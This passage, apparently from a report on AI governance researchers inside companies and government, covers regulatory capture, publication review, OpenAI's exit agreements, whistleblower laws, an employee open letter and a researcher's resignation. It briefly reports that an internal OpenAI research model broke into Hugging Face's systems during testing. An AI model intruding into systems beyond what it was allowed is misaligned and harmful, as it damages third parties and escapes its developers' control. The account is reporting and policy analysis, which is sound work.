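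The experiments can't show what happens over several years in a job that a person chose. Long exposure might strengthen the bias, or repeated contact with evidence might correct it. In Spamann's study, students who had known their roles for five days were less biased than students who had known for under an hour. But the five-day classes also received longer reading material, and he did not assign classes to the two groups at random.

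### Patent examiners and their future employers

Studies of the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee it, follow real careers for much longer. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many later take jobs with firms whose applications they had judged. According to a summary by the patent firm Boult, the data covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and around 1,000 examiners left to join law firms.

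Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Both effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions.

This pattern helps to separate the four explanations. The extra patents were worse than the rest, judging by how often later patents cited them, and they also made broader claims. They should have been at least as good if examiners had learned that certain firms sent in better inventions. If some examiners simply liked certain firms and eventually went to work for them, there is no obvious reason why their leniency should have depended on how many jobs were available. Tabakovic and Wollmann concluded in a VoxEU column, *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, that capture was the most likely explanation.

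However, the study measures only examiners' decisions, so it cannot show whether they knowingly favoured a future employer or sincerely found its applications more convincing. The public gets the same poor patents either way, but disclosure rules and threats of punishment would work better against deliberate favours.

The prospect of a job in industry doesn't have to make officials lenient. A government lawyer who wins difficult cases against companies may impress the firms that defend them, because those firms want lawyers who can win. Patent examiners have less reason to be tough. Tabakovic and Wollmann observed in a brief for the Cato Institute that an examiner can show skill while still granting a patent, much as an academic reviewer can point out a paper's weaknesses and still recommend it. Strict quotas and job interviews give employers other ways to judge an examiner's ability.

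AI governance jobs include both sorts of incentive. A tester at a government institute who finds a way past a model's safeguards shows the skill that AI companies want, and the model's developer will usually be glad to fix the fault. Hoping for a company job might make the tester work harder. An official who decides whether a safety framework is good enough, or whether an incident was serious enough to report, is much more like a patent examiner. The judgement is debatable, a favourable answer pleases the company, and few people will check the decision.

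The pressure to please future employers may be stronger in AI than in the patent study. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an official who offends one loses a large share of their possible employers in the industry. But those companies compete with one another, so a reputation for catching one company's mistakes might help an official get hired by a rival. The patent study also provides little evidence about people already working at a company, who need to please their current employer rather than impress a future one.

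### How 17 experts described capture

A researcher whose judgement has changed may then change public policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about the industry's influence on American AI policy. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, a government hasn't been captured if it adopts a bad rule without any help from companies, or a good rule because a company suggested it.

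By this definition, close work with industry isn't capture in itself. Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement inevitable and desirable because companies have knowledge that regulators need. But applying the definition requires people to agree on what the public interest is. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly and someone who wants to halt it will see capture in different places.

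Wei and colleagues listed 15 ways in which industry can influence policy. These were the four that the experts raised most often, with some of the remedies the study suggests:

| Form of influence | Interviews that raised it | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems, standards and measurements policymakers consider | 15 | Bring in other groups early; require companies to report |
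| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and hearings | 13 | More transparency; stronger civil society groups |
| Academic capture: directing research or promoting particular researchers | 10 | Independent funding, computing power and careers |
| Information management: controlling what officials get to know | 9 | Monitoring and reporting rules that let officials check companies' claims |

The counts show which problems the experts noticed, not how much each one changes policy. The experts' jobs may also have influenced what they noticed. For example, someone in civil society who competes with lobbyists for officials' attention may be especially likely to notice lobbying.

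Agenda-setting is the form of influence a governance researcher inside a company is most likely to take part in unintentionally. For example, the researcher writes a sensible testing standard for the company, a ministry that needs a starting point borrows it, and risks the company never tested for get less attention. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A researcher who has come to share the company's view may be more persuasive than a lobbyist, because officials can tell that the researcher is sincere.

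For the revolving door, Wei and colleagues suggest stricter conflict-of-interest reviews, training in AI for government ethics offices, and better pay and working conditions for regulators. These measures address financial motives. Wei and colleagues also describe cultural capture, in which officials favour the positions of people who belong to their own group, move in their social circles or have higher status. They suggest no specific remedy for it and say that more research is needed. An ethics office can't reasonably ask officials to give up their friends in the way it can ask them to sell their shares. This gap matters for AI governance because the people who write company policies, test models for governments and run non-profits often trained in the same few places.

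### Commitment to an employer and to a cause

A person can be loyal for years to both an employer and a cause that conflicts with the employer's interests. They care enough about the company's success to argue for changes it could accept, and enough about the cause to keep asking for them. On this view, some discomfort is a sign that the arrangement is working, so there is more reason to worry about an employee who no longer feels any conflict.

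Some people in AI companies have kept their own judgement, including Carlsmith, who published his doubts as he joined Anthropic, and Leike, who criticised OpenAI's priorities as he left. These cases don't show what usually happens, because people who gradually came to agree with their employer had no reason to resign or write an essay about it. Former employees' silence is also poor evidence of what they thought, since until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

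Researchers may find it hardest to tell whether they are compromising or have changed their minds. Those who work inside an institution learn to propose what colleagues will accept, as the staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* did. At first, a researcher may ask for a better filter while still thinking that the model needs retraining. After two years of asking for filters, they may think that a filter is enough. They could be right, having seen how well filters work, or they could have forgotten why they wanted retraining. If they wrote down their reasons in the first month, they could at least check whether they can now answer them.

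## What inside researchers can learn and what they may tell others

A researcher can take a job in an organisation simply to learn how it works. This aim is more modest than influence, and even a junior employee can achieve it. But other people benefit only if some of the knowledge leaves the organisation, for instance when the researcher publishes, talks to outsiders, reports a danger to the authorities or moves to another job. Employers and governments restrict all of these.

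### Studying an organisation while changing it

In insider action research, a member of an organisation tries to solve a practical problem there and studies the attempt as it happens. The researcher diagnoses the problem, plans a response, carries it out and evaluates the result. An insider can observe events directly, whereas most research on AI companies relies on what staff remember and are willing to tell an interviewer.

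Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, used this method at a start-up that makes AI products for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related jobs. Simon Jarvers was the start-up's AI governance officer, while Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, of the Technical University of Munich, had no connection with it. The start-up's products did not count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case that changed.

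Jarvers turned the relevant parts of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025 he presented them to eight colleagues (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) in a 90-minute workshop, which was as much time as the company's leaders would pay for. Small groups wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and what it could do next. Everyone then charted the proposals by likely impact and effort. Afterwards, Jarvers and the chief technology officer drew up a 12-month plan and added the tasks to the system developers used for their ordinary work.

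The developers reacted to the requirements in three ways:

| Developers' view | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It matches something we want anyway | Automatic records of what the AI system does | They installed a tool that also helped them trace errors customers reported |
| We already do this | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | They checked the product and documented what it already did |
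| This is paperwork | Detailed technical documentation | They planned some diagrams but called the benefit beyond compliance "negligible" |

The developers gave high ratings to requirements that helped users or themselves, and low ratings to ones that mainly helped auditors and regulators. This is a problem for outsiders, who depend on the documents developers have the least interest in writing well. Some participants left with a better opinion of regulation, but seven of the eight still agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources.

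An interviewer could have discovered that developers dislike paperwork, but Jarvers could also take part in the conversations with managers before the workshop and follow the work for eight weeks afterwards. However, he had designed and led the workshop and had a professional stake in its success. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos admit that he could not fully separate his interpretation from these interests. His colleagues may also have been kinder to him than to a stranger, and because there were only eight of them, he couldn't promise complete anonymity.

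They tried to limit the bias by having an outside researcher help run the workshop and take her own notes. Papakyriakopoulos also challenged Jarvers' claims at weekly meetings. The company checked the manuscript for commercially sensitive information, but they say it did not change or block any findings.

These precautions make the study more credible, but it had no comparison group, so the developers might have installed the same logging tool without a workshop. The company had already earned certificates for managing AI and information security, which made it an unusually willing subject. A governance researcher at a frontier company could use the same method but would have to withhold much more when publishing, and the company might not allow the study if it expected embarrassing results.

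### Models that only employees can use

Anyone can test a model after its release, but outsiders may not even know about a model that a company uses only internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. A company that automates its own AI research could pull further ahead of its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep its best model to itself.

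Employees may know what a model deployed inside their company is used for, which systems it can reach, and whether it has the same safeguards as the public version. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little of this is public, so they had to argue largely from companies' incentives and from how other dangerous industries handle unreleased products.

According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Outsiders might never have heard of it if it hadn't broken into another company's systems. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, even though OpenAI's staff had the model and the records of what it did.

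The insider's advantage also changes over time. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he thought the models inside the laboratories were not much more capable than those the public could use. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he expected to lose access to some information about the latest systems, but believed that enough was public to show that governments should act urgently. A researcher who leaves when companies are using much stronger models internally would lose more.

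Stix and colleagues wanted companies to share information about internal models' abilities and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies. Mikita Balesni, who contributed to their report, later lost his job at OpenAI, he believes because of how he had communicated with outside evaluators. People who agree that someone outside a company should know about these models may still disagree about how much an employee can decide to tell outsiders.

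### Confidentiality and publication review

A confidentiality agreement usually covers trade secrets, unpublished results and business plans, and it continues to apply after the employee leaves. It doesn't normally cover general skills and experience. A former employee can therefore advise a government to start safety tests earlier, but may be unable to support that advice by describing the failed test that convinced them.

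Government researchers can face stricter rules. Americans with access to classified information sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, and many must submit related writing for review before they publish it. British officials can be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act. If intelligence agencies take over more testing of AI models, as Trump's June 2026 order encouraged, a researcher who joined the government to inform the public may be able to say less than a company employee.

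Companies also review what their staff want to publish. They have good reason to, because a paper may reveal customers' data, help a rival or explain how to get past a safeguard. But the same reviewers can delay or soften a finding because it embarrasses the company, and readers cannot tell which reason applied.

Companies similarly filter interviews. One safety researcher at a frontier company has said that large companies generally let only those employees talk to journalists whom they trust not to say anything that would make an alarming headline. Communications staff also often ask for the right to edit podcasts. He advised listeners to assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. This is sensible advice, but a legislator who hears a cheerful interview about safety research may not know to follow it.

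Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published study is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 studies, ten favourable to AI and ten unfavourable. If reviewers approve nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones, the company publishes 12 studies, 75 per cent of them favourable. Someone who checked all 12 would find nothing wrong with them, and would need to know about the other eight to notice the bias.

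### OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality agreements protect information, while non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism, including opinions based on public facts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that did both. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the terms, reported that they banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

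In effect, OpenAI was threatening to take back past pay. The secrecy made this worse, because the public couldn't know that a former employee had a financial reason to keep quiet.

After Vox published its report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. In a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company said it was "incredibly sorry" that it was changing the language only then. OpenAI also said it had never taken vested shares from anyone, but a threat can deter people even if it is never carried out. If a former employee with $2 million in shares thought that giving a critical interview created a 5 per cent risk of losing them, the expected cost of the interview was 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000.

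Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released a majority of its past employees from these clauses. According to Quartz, the exceptions were people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Companies are probably more likely to negotiate mutual agreements with senior people who leave after a dispute, and those people may have the most to tell. The employees OpenAI released still had ordinary confidentiality duties.

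### Why Brundage and Cunningham left

Brundage left five months after OpenAI changed these terms, and he was free to explain why. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had increasingly limited what he could publish. In his own milder account, OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its work from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on every subject that mattered to him. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policies, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much."

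He also left because he lacked time for research he thought important, had already given OpenAI's executives and board much of his advice, and wanted to be less biased. He said it was difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest. He couldn't say which reason mattered most, so his departure is only partial evidence of how strict the publication rules were.

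Brundage expected independence to make his warnings more effective, because people often dismiss industry claims about rapid AI progress as hype. He wrote in his farewell essay that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for artificial general intelligence, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, insiders widely shared this judgement, and it became much more useful to the public once somebody with his experience put it in writing.

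He thought most people offered a job at OpenAI should probably take it, and that safety and security work was more likely than policy research to belong inside a company. Even for policy, he wanted some people inside arguing for good positions.

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a WIRED investigation. WIRED's sources familiar with his farewell message said he told colleagues that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left. Some of WIRED's anonymous sources said the company had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

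Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should still talk about hard subjects. But because OpenAI releases AI as well as studying it, he said, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said its economic work had expanded since it hired its first chief economist.

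Kwon's argument is partly reasonable, but responsibility for outcomes is also a reason to publish bad news, since workers who may lose their jobs need time to prepare. Friedlander's claim doesn't contradict Cunningham's, because a team can publish more papers every year and still hold back the unwelcome ones. OpenAI could answer the accusation much better by listing its studies before it knew the results, as many medical researchers do, and later reporting what happened to each one.

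Cunningham went to METR, where he works on measuring AI capabilities, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. He has more independence there, but he works on a different subject. The public gained an independent expert on AI capabilities but may not get the economic research he couldn't publish at OpenAI.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Some laws protect employees who break confidentiality to report wrongdoing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written with frontier AI companies in mind. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US federal protection comes from older laws written for other purposes.

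| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Who they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
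| US securities laws | Mainly people who report to the financial regulator, and staff of listed companies | Fraud and other breaches of securities law | Mainly the regulator; in some cases a manager |

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports inside the company. But its main protection is narrow. It covers safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or independent evaluators among the people an employee can tell, so an employee who believes that METR has missed something important can't count on its protection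 if they contact METR directly.

The European rules cover more people and allow some public disclosures, for example when the public is in imminent danger. But they depend on a breach of the Act, and a company may do something reckless that the Act doesn't forbid. It also isn't clear how much a European law would help an employee in San Francisco.

Federal law gives immunity to someone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal. Securities law helps workers who report such dangers only indirectly, for instance if the company has also misled its investors about them. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report a serious danger to public safety even if no law has been broken.

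Even a good whistleblower law mostly helps after the employer has retaliated. A fired researcher may win compensation years later, but by then they have lost access to the models and colleagues their work depended on. Governance researchers also often want to report a judgement, such as that a test was too easy or a deadline too short, and it is hard to prove that a judgement describes a specific and substantial danger.

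### Leaving and speaking out

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied people can leave (*exit*) or stay and object (*voice*). Managers have more reason to listen to an objection if the person might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and managers may not hear the best objections. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work.

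When a researcher quits, an AI company has to rehire or replace them, and the departure can also damage its reputation, as the departures of safety staff from OpenAI did in 2024. But researchers can use the threat of quitting only while they still work there. After they leave, they can influence the company only by speaking out, and their knowledge of it becomes more outdated every month.

People in AI safety disagreed about how openly employees should object. In an online discussion before the events of 2026, one critic wanted safety researchers at AI companies to say publicly that everyone, including their own employer, should stop. A researcher at one of the companies replied that he would be shocked if more than 50 of its thousands of employees would say this. He thought writing internal memos and arguing in company-wide channels would be more effective. Public criticism might lead senior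 managers to see safety staff as troublemakers, making it harder to influence the decisions he cared about most.

The critic thought that a dozen respected people at one company could make it much easier for their colleagues to express the view. He also worried that calm interviews with safety researchers made the public think scientists had things under control. A former employee of two leading companies agreed with him. He remembered being afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI even when he didn't much mind whether he stayed or left, and thought in hindsight that there had often been nothing concrete to fear.

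### More than 1,100 signatures

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

The letter doesn't refute the man who doubted that 50 would speak, because its signatories asked for much less than a stop. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the ability to pause later, not a pause now. Somebody who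 thought that AI should advance at full speed for another two years could have signed. Nobody has tested whether 50 employees would publicly ask for everyone to stop.

Signing was also safer than public dissent usually is. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. In Hirschman's terms, signing was voice, but much of it was directed at the government and very little at the signatories' own managers.

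Even so, many employees were careful. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on the software site GitHub shows that 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, or almost 24 per cent, stayed anonymous, even though some of the most powerful people in the industry had endorsed the request. Some may simply have valued their privacy. Others may have worked for companies whose leaders hadn't signed, or felt the same vague fear as the former OpenAI employee. Only 70 signatories added a public comment.

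A joint letter can still change what people are willing to say, because each signatory learns that others agree. Google and OpenAI staff had made this argument in an earlier letter about military AI, after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War. They believed officials were trying to make each company fear that another would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". Companies that might slow down face a similar problem. Each fears losing ground to less cautious rivals, so it helps to have evidence that the rivals' staff have the same worry.

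Altman was already moving in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, and that he said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and the leading companies signed the White House accord. These steps might make it easier to check whether a company has slowed down, but neither is the international effort the signatories requested. The letter may have helped, but the attack alone gave the companies a strong reason to act and probably also explains why so many people signed.

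### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon combined resignation with public criticism. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of developing AI irresponsibly (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

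Unlike the letter's signatories, Coxon criticised his own employer by name, at a financial cost to himself. He left two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. That left him freer to speak than former employees who still own shares. Because he gave up those shares, it is hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, as many people do with similar warnings from chief executives.

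His warning could still be wrong. Axios describes his post as laying out a broad view that AI could end humanity, which people who had never worked at Anthropic already believed. His years there give his opinion more weight, but readers can't judge how much of it rests on things he saw inside the company and couldn't describe.

The post had more than 115 million views within days, far more than any internal memo could have received. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his proposal for pacing AI development. He may have published it sooner because of Coxon, but he had already signed the July letter on the same subject, and a plan that committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators probably took more than four days to prepare.

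The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon also called on other employees to rethink their work. If the most worried employees leave in response, the public may hear several more warnings like his, but Anthropic will have fewer people likely to object at its next launch review.
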